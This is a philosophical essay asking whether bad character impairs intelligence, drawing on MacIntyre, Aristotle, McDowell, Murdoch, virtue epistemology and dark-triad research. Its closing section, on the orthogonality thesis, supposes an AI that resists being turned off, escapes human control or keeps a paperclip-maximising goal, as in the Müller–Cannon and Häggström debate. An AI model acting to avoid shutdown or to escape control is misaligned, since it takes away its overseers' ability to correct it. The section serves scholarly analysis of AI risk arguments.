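MacIntyre makes a strong case that nobody will be able to predict history as astronomers predict eclipses. His second step is weak because people can be reliably effective without laws, like Aristotle's person who knows only that chicken is wholesome. Little (1993), in *On the scope and limits of generalizations in the social sciences*, argues that social explanations depend on finding causal mechanisms, not on laws. A manager might understand how paying salespeople by the number of contracts leads them to sign up customers who can't pay, without being able to predict how many salespeople will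 do so.

MacIntyre's generals are also evidence against this step. Napoleon and Lee won repeatedly, and on his account they won because they did not rely on supposed laws of war. He could reply that this was genius, which business schools cannot teach. But then the absence of laws shows only that such effectiveness is hard to teach, not that it does not exist.

MacIntyre considers managers who claim only a modest competence in a limited field. He accepts their claim but answers that such competence could never justify the power they have. That may be so, but his answer is about what their effectiveness would justify, and he concedes that they are effective to some degree.

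### A trial in Indian cotton mills

To find out whether the clergyman's prayers bring rain, one could choose at random which parishes pray and then compare the rainfall. Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2013), in *Does Management Matter?*, tested management in a similar way by randomly assigning 28 plants in 17 firms that wove cotton fabric to a treatment or a control group. Consultants from a large firm diagnosed the problems in both groups but helped only the treatment plants put the recommendations into practice. Bloom and colleagues describe the treatment as five months of extensive consulting.

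MacIntyre argued in 1979 that statistics alone can never establish a cause, since any correlation fits countless causal explanations. Randomly assigning plants helps answer this objection because better-run firms cannot select themselves into the treatment group. Chance may still produce a difference, especially with so few firms, but researchers can estimate how likely that is.

According to Bloom and colleagues, the new practices raised productivity by 17 per cent in the first year, and within three years the firms that adopted them had opened more plants. An earlier working paper had put the productivity gain at 11 per cent. According to Innovation Growth Lab's summary of the trial, quality defects fell by about a third and stocks by about a sixth, while annual profits rose by about $325,000.

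J-PAL's *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India* suggests why the owners had not done this before: many seem not to have believed that simple practices, such as recording defects, would pay, and often had not heard of less common ones, such as daily factory meetings. J-PAL calls this evidence speculative. If this explanation is right, the consultants knew something useful that the owners did not, which is what people ordinarily mean by expertise.

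In *Do Management Interventions Last?* (2020), Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues returned to the plants nine years after the experiment. The plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, often because managers had left or directors had no time. But Bloom and colleagues still found a large gap in practices between the treatment and control plants, and a gap in performance too. Many practices had spread to other plants in the same firm, though few had spread to other firms.

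These results are good evidence that some managerial expertise is real. The practices also transfer between industries to some extent, since some were principles Toyota had developed for making cars. MacIntyre could fairly answer that much of the advice concerned defects, machines and stocks of yarn, which, unlike people, don't respond strategically to a manager's decisions. A trial of seventeen firms in one industry also can't show that a good manager could run a school or a ministry equally well. The trial therefore refutes the claim that managers only seem to be effective, but not the claim that nobody has expertise general enough to justify giving managers power over every kind of organisation.

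The follow-up also illustrates the first charge. Innovation Growth Lab reports that the plants which received the full consulting had cut their workforce by a quarter, and that looms per employee rose by 26.7 per cent. This counts as a gain if labour is simply a cost. But whether the town gained depends on what happened to the people who no longer worked there, and looms per employee does not measure that.

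### Candy and chess

Productivity and profit are external goods in MacIntyre's sense. He explains the term with the example of an intelligent seven-year-old who has no particular wish to learn chess but badly wants candy. An adult offers the child 50 cents' worth of candy for playing a weekly game and another 50 cents' worth for winning, and plays so that winning is difficult but possible. MacIntyre argues that as long as the child wants only the candy, the child has no reason not to cheat if cheating will succeed. He hopes that in time the child will come to value what chess itself offers, such as analytical skill, strategic imagination and the intensity of competition. Cheating would then defeat the child's own purpose.

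In MacIntyre's example of a child who plays chess to win candy, the candy is external to chess because there are other ways to get it. The goods of chess are internal because people can get them only by playing chess or some similar game, and only people with experience of such games can judge them properly. MacIntyre calls an activity a practice if it is cooperative and fairly complex and has its own internal goods and standards of excellence. His examples include farming, architecture and medicine.

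Suppose one child plays honestly and wins a quarter of the games. She earns an average of 50 + 0.25 × 50 = 62.5 cents a week, or $32.50 a year. Another child secretly copies moves from a chess computer, wins every week and earns $52. Measured by candy, the second child is a much more effective player. But he has never found a good move himself, so he lacks the skill and pleasure the first child has gained, and more years of winning this way would not give them to him.

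A harder case is a child who wants only candy but never cheats, because the adult watches closely. She might study hard and play brilliantly. MacIntyre does not deny that great chess players can be mean-spirited, but he says that they depend on the virtues of others to keep the practice going, and that they deny themselves internal goods that even mediocre players may enjoy. The first point resembles Habermas's claim about lies and honest speech, and both are compatible with some people exploiting the rest. The second is plausible for a player who is indifferent to chess, but less so for one who loves the game and is mean to opponents.

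MacIntyre thinks that honesty, courage and justice are virtues partly because people need them to achieve internal goods. Institutions such as hospitals and chess clubs also need money and status to survive, and there is always a danger that pursuing these will displace the internal goods. Another extract on For Work / Against Work adds that managers who cannot give reasons for an end have to lure people with external goods, as the adult lures the child. In a later book quoted in Church Life Journal's *MacIntyre, Management, and the Possibility of Virtuous Work*, MacIntyre warns that managers who control a workplace may use methods that harm excellence. A hospital manager who rates wards by how quickly patients leave may never learn what good nursing is, because he can rate them without knowing it.

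### In defence of neutral office

MacIntyre applies his criticism to both public and private organisations. Paul du Gay's *In Praise of Bureaucracy* (2000) defends public officials against it. Du Gay argues that critics such as MacIntyre judge bureaucrats by the ideal of a whole person who brings all their moral convictions to everything they do. He thinks this overlooks the ethics of office, which requires officials to follow procedure, to keep their private enthusiasms out of their work and to serve governments they did not vote for.

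A clerk who thinks a religion is wicked might receive a passport application from one of its preachers. If she acted as a whole person, she might deliberately lose the form, but as an official she issues the passport, which takes some self-discipline. Du Gay traces this ideal of official conduct to Weber and to the need for civil peace among people who disagree about ultimate values. In a later paper, *The Bureaucratic Vocation*, he argues that bureaucratic practices help to secure individual rights and freedoms as well as peace.

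This is a good reply to the suggestion that neutral officials have no morality. It also shows that an official's authority need not rest on effectiveness. The clerk can refuse an incomplete application because the law gives her that job, even if she is bad at predicting what people will do.

But du Gay's reply supports MacIntyre's first charge in one respect, since it defends neutrality as a moral achievement and not as the absence of moral commitments. It also leaves a problem about the ends officials serve. In 1967 MacIntyre wrote of specialists such as Adolf Eichmann, who boasted that they only arranged transport, whether the cargo was sheep or Jews. A defender of du Gay could say that Eichmann is a poor example of the ethics of office because the Nazis had replaced impartial law with loyalty to a leader. This seems fair, but a legislature can also pass wicked laws by the proper procedure,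 and an official then needs a way to recognise when to refuse.

Du Gay's defence does not extend easily to company executives, whose authority depends much more on results. Sinnicks (2016), in *Leadership After Virtue*, thinks that MacIntyre's Weberian picture of them is at best outdated and that management does not aim to be value-free. But Sinnicks finds that the newer emphasis on charismatic leadership supports MacIntyre's central charge, because it seems to embody emotivism even more. An executive who inspires his staff with a "vision" no longer pretends to be value-free, but he may still choose his words only for their effect.

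### How far the charges reach

MacIntyre's stronger argument is that means are rarely neutral. It does not depend on a theory of social science, and the power company's filter and the lost jobs in the cotton mills illustrate it. His other argument, that general effectiveness does not exist, is weaker because he demands laws where experience and an understanding of mechanisms may be enough.

Neither charge gives much reason to think that the poisoner lacks intelligence. Her means are not neutral, since she has to deceive a man who trusts her, but that is a further wrong, not a mistake in her planning. The second charge hardly applies to her, because she does not claim a general ability to run organisations. She needs to know her drug and the habits of one man.

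## Does bad character damage the ability to reason?

MacIntyre's criticisms of managers gave little reason to doubt the poisoner's skill. The dependence claim challenges it more directly. If bad character weakens reasoning even about means, the poisoner's hatred should make her worse at judging her drug or her victim's habits. Aristotle seems to support the claim when he says wickedness deceives people about the starting points of action, but he also limits how much wickedness damages reasoning.

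### The merchant and the triangle

Aristotle says that temperance is called *sophrosune* in Greek because it preserves practical wisdom. He claims that pleasure and pain destroy only judgements about what to do, not judgements such as that a triangle's angles equal two right angles (1140b11–20). He reasons that actions start from ends, and someone ruined by pleasure or pain no longer sees the end for which he ought to act.

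Suppose a wine merchant has drunk heavily for years and thinks this is the best way to live. He can still work out that a 225-litre barrel fills 300 bottles of 0.75 litres. He can also tell which vintage will sell and which customer is about to haggle. But he cannot see that he ought to drink less.

The barrel is like the triangle. The vintage is harder to classify, since the merchant acts on his judgement of it, but Aristotle's explanation gives no reason to expect a mistake there. The merchant has lost sight of the right end, and he doesn't need it to know what his customers like. He will reach some wrong conclusions about means, such as that he should open another bottle now. These follow from his false view of the end, and the same reasoning from a true view would lead him to better conclusions. So the passage supports a claim about ends, but gives almost no support to the claim that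 vice weakens reasoning about means.

Aristotle may have been wrong to think that pleasure and pain distort judgements about what to do but not judgements about mathematics. A surveyor who will gain a field if a corner measures 91 degrees rather than 89 has a motive to misread the angle, and the merchant may lose count of his glasses. Desire can distort people's judgement on any subject where they have something to gain from a particular answer.

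Even if bad character also damaged reasoning about matters of fact, it would not make bad people worse reasoners in general. A poisoner gets what she wants only if the dose is right, so her hatred gives her a reason to measure it carefully. Her hatred is more likely to mislead her about whether her enemy deserves to die. Good people also prefer some answers to others, and this can mislead them too. A loving father may be slower than his neighbours to realise that his son is a thief.

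### Vice that is unaware of itself

In Book 7, Aristotle adds that a vicious man is unaware of his vice, while a weak-willed man is aware of his weakness (1150b36). The weak-willed man tends to regret what he has done, but an intemperate man stands by his choice because he thinks he ought to pursue every pleasure. Aristotle compares vice to a chronic disease such as consumption, and weakness of will to epilepsy, which comes and goes.

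Another translation of the line from *Book 7* is that the vicious man does not know "the nature of his acts". This means that he does not know his acts are bad. It cannot mean that he has no idea what he is doing, because a poisoner who thought she was serving plain tea would not be a murderer.

Aristotle compares ends with the starting points of mathematics, which suggests how someone could fail to notice her own vice. Suppose a student assumes that the angles of a triangle add up to 200 degrees. Given angles of 60 and 70 degrees, he concludes that the third is 70, when it is 50. His subtraction is correct, so checking it won't reveal the mistake. A vicious person could miss her vice in the same way, because if she checks her reasoning, she will find that each step follows.

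The student could discover his mistake by measuring a triangle, but a vicious person has no comparable check, because Aristotle thinks people learn the right view of the end only through virtue. This explains why Aristotle calls the intemperate man incurable.

Solis points out in *Curable and Incurable Vice in Aristotle* that the vicious people of Book 7 seem wholehearted and free of regret, while those of Book 9, chapter 4, are full of conflict and regret. Interpreters disagree about whether the two accounts are consistent, though Solis thinks they are. *Does Aristotle Have a Consistent Account of Vice?* (2003) notes that in several places Aristotle clearly gives reason the leading role in explaining vicious action.

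The dependence claim would have better support if all vicious people were as divided as those in Book 9, because inner conflict can spoil a person's plans. A poisoner who kept losing heart might throw away the dose and then buy more from the same chemist, making her easier to identify. But conflict can also spoil the plans of decent people, as when a doctor cannot bring herself to give a patient bad news. And if some vicious people are wholehearted, as Book 7 suggests, they would escape this damage.

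### Seeing what a situation requires

McDowell (1979) argues in *Virtue and Reason* that virtue is a way of perceiving. In one of his examples, someone misses a pleasant party to talk to a friend in trouble. He says that a kind person does such things because the situation requires it. If she also needed the reward of a good reputation, her action would not show kindness. She must therefore notice, each time, that the situation requires it. McDowell calls this reliable sensitivity "a sort of perceptual capacity" and says it gives her knowledge. Since her noticing fully explains what she does, he concludes that her virtue consists in this sensitivity.

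A kind person must notice more than feelings. Sometimes the important fact is that one person has a right to something, even though giving it to him will upset someone else. Someone who noticed only the feelings would then do the wrong thing, so McDowell agrees with Aristotle that nobody can fully possess one virtue without the rest.

McDowell also thinks that no set of rules could replace this sensitivity. However carefully someone wrote the rules down, there would be cases in which applying them mechanically would strike the virtuous person as wrong. For example, "Comfort friends in trouble" is a good rule, but not when a friend wants to be left alone. She has learned to see which fact matters most in each case, and McDowell calls this perceiving what is salient.

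One objection is that two people might see the situation in exactly the same way and only one of them stay with the friend, in which case virtue would require something besides perception, perhaps a desire to help. McDowell replies that the one who leaves does not see quite what the virtuous person sees, because a desire to do something else has clouded his appreciation of it. For the virtuous person, the friend's trouble "silences" the pleasures of the party, so that here and now they are no reason to go at all, rather than a reason that is outweighed. Someone who feels the pull of the party and resists it has self-control, which Aristotle distinguishes from virtue.

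Many readers find this too demanding. It seems possible to be entirely kind and still be sorry to miss the party. *Silencing, Psychological Conflict, and the Distinction between Virtue and Self-Control* considers philosophers who reject silencing but still hold that a virtuous person never feels torn. The paper argues that they cannot consistently do both. If acting virtuously can involve a real loss, and a virtuous person can justifiably feel bad about that loss, there is no principled reason why she should not also be tempted to avoid it.

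This affects the dependence claim because silencing is McDowell's main reason for thinking that anyone who acts less than virtuously must see less clearly. Without silencing, two people could both see that the friend needs company and that the party would be fun, and differ only in which they care about more.

### Murdoch on attention

McDowell warns that "selfish fantasy distorts our vision" of what matters ethically, and credits the thought to the philosopher and novelist Iris Murdoch. In *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970), Murdoch describes a mother who thinks her son has married beneath him. She finds her daughter-in-law common, noisy and childish, but always treats her politely. She then reflects that she may be snobbish and is certainly jealous, and decides to look again. She gradually comes to see the young woman as spontaneous and youthful. The mother's outward behaviour has not changed,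 and the daughter-in-law need not have changed.

Murdoch calls this kind of looking "attention", a word she takes from Simone Weil, and describes it as a just and loving gaze directed at an individual. She thinks most moral failure comes from seeing other people through our own anxieties and wishes. On this view, the mother's jealousy made her misjudge someone, and she needed a better attitude to see that person properly.

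Such errors could certainly spoil a plan. Suppose the poisoner sends her enemy a bottle of poisoned brandy. She hates him so much that she assumes he is a miser who will drink it alone, but he gives it to a sick neighbour. If she had judged his character more fairly, she could have planned the murder better.

But she could also have discovered his generosity by watching him closely, without any love. Hatred can make someone a patient observer, and a poisoner may know when her enemy takes his tea even if his friends do not. Love doesn't guarantee accuracy either, as the father of the thief shows. Murdoch could answer that the father's affection was unjust, since he was protecting a comforting idea of his son. This seems right, but it means the wish for comfort caused the error, and a cold and wicked person may have less of that wish than a kind one.

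### Could a manipulator see the same things?

Suppose two guests at a funeral notice, at about the same moment, that the widow is lonely and trying to hide it. One sits with her all afternoon out of kindness. The other sits with her too, because he wants control of her savings.

McDowell can accept this. He is willing to grant, for the sake of argument, that knowing a friend is in trouble and open to comfort moves nobody without some further concern. The manipulator can have that knowledge. But in McDowell's view, he does not see her loneliness as a reason to comfort her that silences all other reasons.

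This may be a defect, but it does not make the manipulator less able to get the money. He fails to recognise a reason, and anyone who calls this a failure of rationality is making the rationality claim. For the dependence claim to be true, he must miss something he could have used to get the money.

McDowell's remarks about rules suggest a better argument that the manipulator would misjudge kind people. If nobody can write down the things that kind people respond to, an outsider cannot learn them from a list. McDowell says that we understand a virtuous person's actions only by grasping, from within, their distinctive way of seeing situations. Someone who cannot grasp it might predict kind people's actions well in familiar cases but badly in new ones. The manipulator might expect the widow to be grateful when he offers to clear out her husband's clothes, and be astonished when she throws him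 out.

However, McDowell adds in a note that people can appreciate what a way of thinking is like from the inside without sharing it, if it is close enough to their own. Most manipulators grew up in families and have been lonely themselves. The manipulator also only needs to know how one widow will respond to him, rather than understand kindness in general, and he can watch her face and change the subject. McDowell's argument would apply more strongly to a manipulator who had nothing in common with the people he wanted to deceive, though even he might learn a good deal by trial and error.

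### Do good inquirers have to love the truth?

Philosophers who study knowledge have had a similar dispute about intellectual virtues, such as open-mindedness, thoroughness and intellectual courage. Linda Zagzebski, in *Virtues of the Mind* (1996), models them on Aristotle's virtues of character and regards them as a kind of moral virtue. On her account, an intellectual virtue combines a motive, which comes ultimately from a desire for truth, with reliable success in achieving what the motive aims at. An open-minded scientist, for example, listens to her critics because she wants to get things right, and listening usually helps her do so.

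James Montmarquet, in *Epistemic Virtue and Doxastic Responsibility* (1993), puts even more weight on the motive. He does not require success in reaching the truth, because great scientists of the past may have been as conscientious as their successors even though many of their theories were false. Jason Baehr, in *The Inquiring Mind* (2011), holds that intellectual virtues make someone a better person in an intellectual respect because they involve caring about goods such as knowledge and understanding for their own sake.

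Ernest Sosa and John Greco take a different approach, called virtue reliabilism. For them, an intellectual virtue is any stable ability that dependably produces true beliefs in suitable conditions, so good eyesight and a good memory count. Sosa compares belief to archery. An archer's shot is "apt" if it hits the target because of her skill, and a belief amounts to knowledge, at least of a basic kind, if it is true because of the believer's competence. Greco similarly describes knowledge as success that comes from ability. The archer's motive doesn't affect whether her shot is apt, so it can be apt even if she shoots only for prize money.

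The reliabilists seem right about ordinary knowledge. If the lights go out while a woman is reading, she knows at once that the room is dark, whatever her motives. Baehr himself uses such a case against theories on which knowledge always requires virtues of character, so he can accept that a poisoner knows which dose will kill. Zagzebski can less easily accept this, because she defines knowledge in terms of acts of intellectual virtue, and the poisoner may want the truth about the dose only because it is useful to her.

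### A researcher who wants fame or harm

An able chemist might want only to be famous and not care about truth for its own sake. To her, a true but dull result would be worth 10, while a false but exciting one would be worth 40 if nobody exposed it and −100 if somebody did. If the chance of exposure is one half, the false result has an expected value of 20 − 50 = −30, and she publishes the true one. If the chance is one in ten, its expected value is 36 − 10 = 26, and she publishes the false one.

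A scientist who loves fame is a good source of information only where other people check her work. But her love of fame has not yet made her reason badly, because she can publish a falsehood without believing it. She may know exactly what her experiment showed, and to fake the results well, she has to know what real ones would look like.

A chemist who wants only to harm people needs the truth even more than the famous chemist does. The famous chemist can fool her audience, but deception can't make a drug deadlier, so the poisoner's plan fails if she ignores a failed test. On Sosa's and Greco's accounts, both chemists could have every ability that knowledge requires. Baehr would deny that either is intellectually virtuous, however much they know.

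The difference in motive could still affect what they discover. Suppose both chemists see an odd reading with no obvious bearing on their aims. They ignore it, one because no journal would be interested and the other because it would not help her kill people, while a curious colleague spends a month on it and finds a new compound. Her love of truth led her to discover something the chemists might have been glad to know. Sosa can accept this, since he allows that traits such as curiosity and persistence help put people in a position to know things, even if knowledge does not consist in exercising those traits.

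The famous chemist may also deceive herself, in which case a fault of character does damage her reasoning. Ten years later, a student finds what may be a flaw in the theory that made her name. She has a strong motive to think the student incompetent, and may sincerely come to believe it.

But suppose her colleague has spent those ten years on a drug for dying children and hopes desperately that it works. When the student finds a flaw in that trial, the colleague has a similar motive to explain it away, although her hope is admirable. Both need to care more about whether they are right. The chemist could do this without becoming kinder, and the colleague's kindness is part of why she is tempted to explain the flaw away.

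### Dark traits and test scores

Psychologists have studied whether people with unpleasant personalities are more or less intelligent than others. They often group three traits as the dark triad. Psychopathy combines a lack of remorse and empathy with manipulation and antisocial behaviour. Machiavellianism is a cold readiness to manipulate people, and narcissism is a sense of superiority and a wish to dominate.

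Michels (2021), in *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, combined the results of 143 studies. A correlation of −1 would mean that people with darker personalities always scored lower on intelligence tests, and a correlation of 1 would mean that they always scored higher.

| Trait | People tested | Correlation with intelligence | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | 34,253 | −0.075 | −0.100 to −0.050 |
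| Machiavellianism | 1,901 | 0.024 | −0.022 to 0.069 |
| Narcissism | 2,634 | 0.025 | −0.013 to 0.063 |

The relation between psychopathy and intelligence is statistically significant but tiny. Someone one standard deviation above average in psychopathy would be expected to score about one IQ point lower. The relation was mostly with the impulsive and criminal side of psychopathy. Superficial charm and the tendency to manipulate people, which matter more to a poisoner, seemed to have no relation to intelligence.

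O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues (2013) found similar results in an earlier review, *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection*. Among 10,313 people, excluding prisoners and psychiatric patients, the average correlations between Dark Triad traits and intelligence ranged from −0.05 to 0.03. They concluded that people with these traits are on average neither evil geniuses nor "brute dullards".

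Not all the evidence fits. When Michels pooled the original scores of 966 people from seven studies, he found a moderate correlation with psychopathy of −0.32. He thinks the larger analysis is probably more credible, but says many of its studies may have underestimated the relation because they covered too narrow a range of people. In the other direction, *Grandiose narcissism associates with higher cognitive performance under stress* mentions a more recent meta-analysis by Stanek and Ones that linked Machiavellianism with fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

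These results count against the idea that bad character generally makes people much less intelligent, but they are a poor test of the dependence claim. Intelligence tests consist largely of problems like Aristotle's triangle, where the test-taker has no stake in the answer, and Aristotle never said that vice would damage that kind of judgement. A better test would compare how well people judge questions where they want a particular answer, such as whether a rival deserved his promotion.

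The correlations also don't establish what causes what. A slight correlation between psychopathy and low scores could arise because bad character damages reasoning, or because people who reason poorly are more likely to turn to crime, which raises their score on many tests of psychopathy. Researchers would have to follow the same people for years to find out whether wickedness gradually damages judgement. A high score for narcissism is also not the same as vice in Aristotle's sense, and a murderer who hated only one man might score low on all three traits.

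There is better evidence that some manipulators miss things that other people see. *Cold hearts and dark minds* reviews studies of cognitive empathy, which is understanding what other people feel, whether or not one shares the feeling. On average, cognitive empathy had a correlation of −0.23 with psychopathy, −0.09 with Machiavellianism and 0.06 with narcissism, though the last could be due to chance. People high in psychopathy therefore seem to be somewhat worse at reading others, as McDowell and Murdoch might have expected. But psychopathy accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in cognitive empathy, so many callous people could still read others very well. People high in psychopathy may also understand others less because they take less interest in them, in which case a manipulator might be better at reading a victim whose money he wanted.

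### Caring about truth and caring about the good

The most convincing cases of bad character damaging reasoning are the jealous mother, the vain chemist and the surveyor who wants the field. Each of these people wants a particular answer more than the right one. Someone who never cared whether her beliefs were true would be bad at almost everything, including crimes such as murder, so there is a good argument that effective reasoning requires some concern for truth.

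The argument that effective reasoning requires concern for the good is much weaker. A person's concern for truth may be purely practical. A poisoner wants to be right about the dose because she wants her enemy dead, and that motive may be all she needs to work it out. Curiosity would probably help her learn more about chemistry in general, but she might manage without it.

A wicked person can also love truth for its own sake. A doctor might secretly infect prisoners to find out how a disease spreads, yet want no fame or money, record his failures honestly and give up his favourite theory when the evidence goes against it. He may have the motive that Baehr and Montmarquet ask for, and his love of truth is part of what makes him dangerous. Zagzebski, who regards intellectual virtues as moral virtues, might say that his curiosity is not a virtue if it leads him to treat people like this, but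 he would still be learning how the disease spreads.

One could try to connect the two kinds of concern by arguing that there are truths about what is good, which someone who cared about truth in general would want to know. The doctor's failure to ask whether he may infect people would then be a gap in his curiosity. That is a fair criticism if there are such truths, but nobody investigates everything, and this gap need not make him worse at medicine, any more than a lack of interest in music would. Even if he did ask, he might conclude correctly that the experiments are wrong and carry on with them.

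Like Habermas's liar, the doctor depends on other people's honesty, since he relies on published results he has no time to check. If his colleagues find out what he has done, he may lose them and his access to a laboratory. He would then have less evidence to reason from, but his ability to reason would be no worse.

The evidence therefore supports only the mild claim that some faults of character tend to distort some judgements, not the strong version that would contradict the orthogonality thesis. A bad end gives an agent a reason to believe falsehoods only when they are comforting or flattering, or serve some other wish. An agent that wanted only to achieve its end would have no such wish.

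## Is intelligence an evaluative concept?

The conceptual claim is that judging ends well is part of what "intelligent" means. If so, the poisoner could plan perfectly and still not be intelligent, regardless of how a bad character affects reasoning. Whether the claim is right depends partly on what kind of evaluation the word expresses.

### Thick concepts

Some words evaluate a thing without describing it much. An employer learns little about a candidate if her referee writes only that she is good. Calling her tactful tells the employer something about how she behaves and also that the referee approves. Philosophers call concepts like "good" and "wrong" thin and those like "tactful" and "cruel" thick. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, applying a thick concept seems somehow to involve both evaluation and non-evaluative description.

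In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Bernard Williams said that the world guides how people apply concepts like cruelty, and that these concepts guide action. Whether a remark was cruel depends on facts about what the speaker intended and how much it hurt, so people can be wrong about it. Someone who accepts that the remark was cruel usually has a reason not to repeat it.

Elstein and Hurka (2009) report that many earlier philosophers, including Henry Sidgwick and G. E. Moore, thought a few thin concepts were enough to express every moral judgement. On that view, "cruel" is shorthand for a description together with "bad".

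### Can the two parts be separated?

John McDowell argued that description and evaluation cannot be separated in concepts like courage. If "courageous" meant "faces danger in such-and-such a way" plus an expression of approval, someone who saw nothing admirable in courage could learn the descriptive part and apply the word to new cases as well as anyone. McDowell doubts that such a person could do this. A soldier who holds his position and a witness who testifies against a gang are both courageous, while a motorcyclist who races through red lights for fun is not, though he faces danger too. An outsider who did not see the point of admiring the first two might find no pattern to follow. In *Shapelessness and the Thick*, Roberts (2011) uses this "disentangling argument" to clarify what it means to call a concept irreducibly thick.

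Simon Blackburn replied that a shared reaction could explain the pattern. Jokes have little in common except that they amuse people, and someone with no sense of humour would be bad at predicting which new ones will be funny. But this does not show that funniness is more than a variety of features and our tendency to laugh at them. Blackburn also thought that the attitude often comes from the speaker's tone rather than the word. A man may say "fat" with contempt, for example, but contempt is not part of the word's meaning.

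The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Thick Ethical Concepts* explains an analogy from Edward Harcourt and Alan Thomas, who suggest that brutal is related to bad as red is related to coloured. Being red is one way of being coloured, but nobody can define red as "coloured" plus some further feature that is not itself redness. Likewise, being brutal may be one way of being bad, with no separate descriptive part.

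In *The Lewd, the Rude and the Nasty* (2013), Pekka Väyrynen defends the pragmatic view that the evaluation comes from what speakers generally assume when they use the word and is not part of its meaning. Eklund (2014), in *Thickness and Evaluation*, describes the book as the first book-length study of thick concepts. Väyrynen notes that people who call a show lewd usually convey that sexual display of that kind is bad. But they tend to convey this even when they say that a show is not lewd, which would be strange if badness were part of what they were denying. A man can also say, without contradicting himself, that he enjoyed the carnival but wishes it had been more lewd.

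This dispute matters less to the conceptual claim than one might expect. "Intelligent" is usually a compliment, but a compliment may praise only one thing about a person. Calling someone graceful praises how they move, and a murderer can be graceful. Even if McDowell is right about thick concepts and "intelligent" is one of them, calling someone intelligent may evaluate only how well they think. If Harcourt and Thomas are right, being intelligent may be one way of being good at thinking, and the poisoner is good at thinking. On Väyrynen's view, one could call her intelligent and add that her intelligence is very unfortunate.

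A defender of the conceptual claim could answer that people think about ends as well as means, so nobody who thinks badly about ends is good at thinking. But we don't normally require people to think well about everything before we call them intelligent. A brilliant mathematician may be hopeless at judging character. The defender needs to show that ends are a special case, so that someone who thinks badly about them isn't intelligent.

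### Four words

One can test whether intelligence is an evaluative concept by asking whether it sounds contradictory to call someone very intelligent and thoroughly evil. But a person might judge correctly what is worth doing and do evil anyway, so a second sentence tests the conceptual claim more directly. Most English speakers would probably give the verdicts in the table.

| Word | "She is very … and thoroughly evil" | "She is very … but has no idea what is worth wanting" |
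|---|---|---|
| Wise | Contradictory | Contradictory |
| Courageous | Odd to some people | Acceptable |
| Clever | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Intelligent | Acceptable | Acceptable |

In her essay *Virtues and Vices* (1978), Philippa Foot agrees with Aristotle that cleverness can serve any end, while wisdom serves only good ones. In her view, a wise person knows how to achieve certain good ends that belong to human life in general, such as friendship and bringing up children, and knows how much particular ends are worth. A man who gave up all his friends for a slightly larger office might be very clever about getting the office, but he would be wrong about its worth.

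Sidgwick had found something similar in ordinary usage. In *The Methods of Ethics*, he says that the common-sense meaning of "a wise man" seems to be someone who attains all the different rational ends at once. He thought wisdom included both choosing the best means to given ends and deciding on the ends.

Aristotle says practical wisdom requires cleverness, but Foot says some people are wise "without being at all clever or well informed". Suppose a woman left school at fourteen and is slow with figures, but her neighbours bring her their family quarrels because she can see what matters in them. Foot would call her wise. Aristotle could reply that she must be clever about quarrels, since her advice works. On either view, she does not need much of what intelligence tests measure.

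"Courageous" is a harder case. In a passage quoted in *Philippa Foot and I Exchange Words*, Foot asks about a sordid murder. We can suppose that the murderer kills for money and at great risk to himself. He is certainly not a coward, and people might say the crime took courage, but many hesitate to call it a courageous act. Foot suggests that courage may fail to operate as a virtue in him, much as a poison may fail to act as a poison in some circumstances.

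One could apply the same solution to intelligence and say that the poisoner has it, but that it does not operate as an excellence in her. This may describe her well, but it means accepting that she is intelligent, so it does not support the conceptual claim.

### What such a test can show

If "intelligent" included good judgement about ends, the second sentence in the table should sound contradictory, as it does when "wise" replaces "intelligent". It does not, and parents say such things about their gifted children. This is good evidence that the conceptual claim is wrong about the ordinary word.

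The evidence is weaker for "courageous" because a sentence can sound odd without being contradictory. "He is very generous and thoroughly evil" is surprising because generous people are rarely evil, but we can imagine a gangster who gives away half his money. If Väyrynen is right, some of the oddness may also come from what people expect a speaker to approve of rather than from the word's meaning.

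The test also cannot rule out a second, richer sense of "intelligent". Someone who says that a man was not very intelligent to spend forty years chasing money may be criticising his goal, though she may only mean that the money did not make him happy. People could also deliberately adopt a richer sense, just as Bostrom adopted a narrow one.

The test also does not show which combinations of traits are possible. Before chemists discovered hydrogen, nobody would have heard a contradiction in "water that contains no hydrogen", although no such water could exist. In the same way, "very intelligent and thoroughly evil" could make sense even if no such person could exist, so the test does not prove the orthogonality thesis.

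### The general and the foot soldier

Müller and Cannon rely on a richer concept of intelligence when they object that the usual case for AI risk uses the word in two senses. Their reasoning is roughly as follows:

1. A program that only finds good chess moves cannot threaten humanity, however well it plays, because it knows nothing about the world outside the board.
2. To become a threat, it would have to consider the wider situation. It might realise, for example, that it cannot win if someone turns it off.
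3. Human beings can also widen their view in this way, and when they do, they sometimes question their goals. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both to enjoy the game, and let the child win.
4. It would be arbitrary to suppose that a machine could consider everything relevant to its goal except whether the goal was worth pursuing.
5. So a machine intelligent enough to escape human control could also reflect on its goals, and there is no reason to think that this kind of intelligence is compatible with any goal whatever.

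They compare the two kinds of intelligence to a foot soldier and a general. The soldier finds good ways to carry out his orders, while the general has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

The comparison shows that a planner needs more than the ability to follow orders, but it does not establish the fifth step. The general gives up the battle for the sake of the war, so she is still choosing means. To do what Müller and Cannon have in mind, she would have to ask whether the war was worth fighting, and a general could be excellent at her job without ever asking that.

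In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) accepts that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its final goal. But like Bostrom, he thinks it would usually keep that goal, because it would have no other standard for judging alternatives. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips would judge a new goal by how many paperclips adopting it would produce.

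Müller and Cannon list thoughts that a machine devoted to Go supposedly cannot have, such as that killing all humans has negative utility. Häggström replies that the machine could easily consider this thought and reject it. If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, the thought is false when killing all humans leaves the number of wins unchanged. A very intelligent machine would also be less likely than we are to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese.

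He does describe a case in which the machine would change its goal. A more powerful machine threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the first machine adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and offers 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it does. The first machine accepts because this gets it more paperclips. It ends up with a goal that many people would prefer, but it never judged its old goal to be bad.

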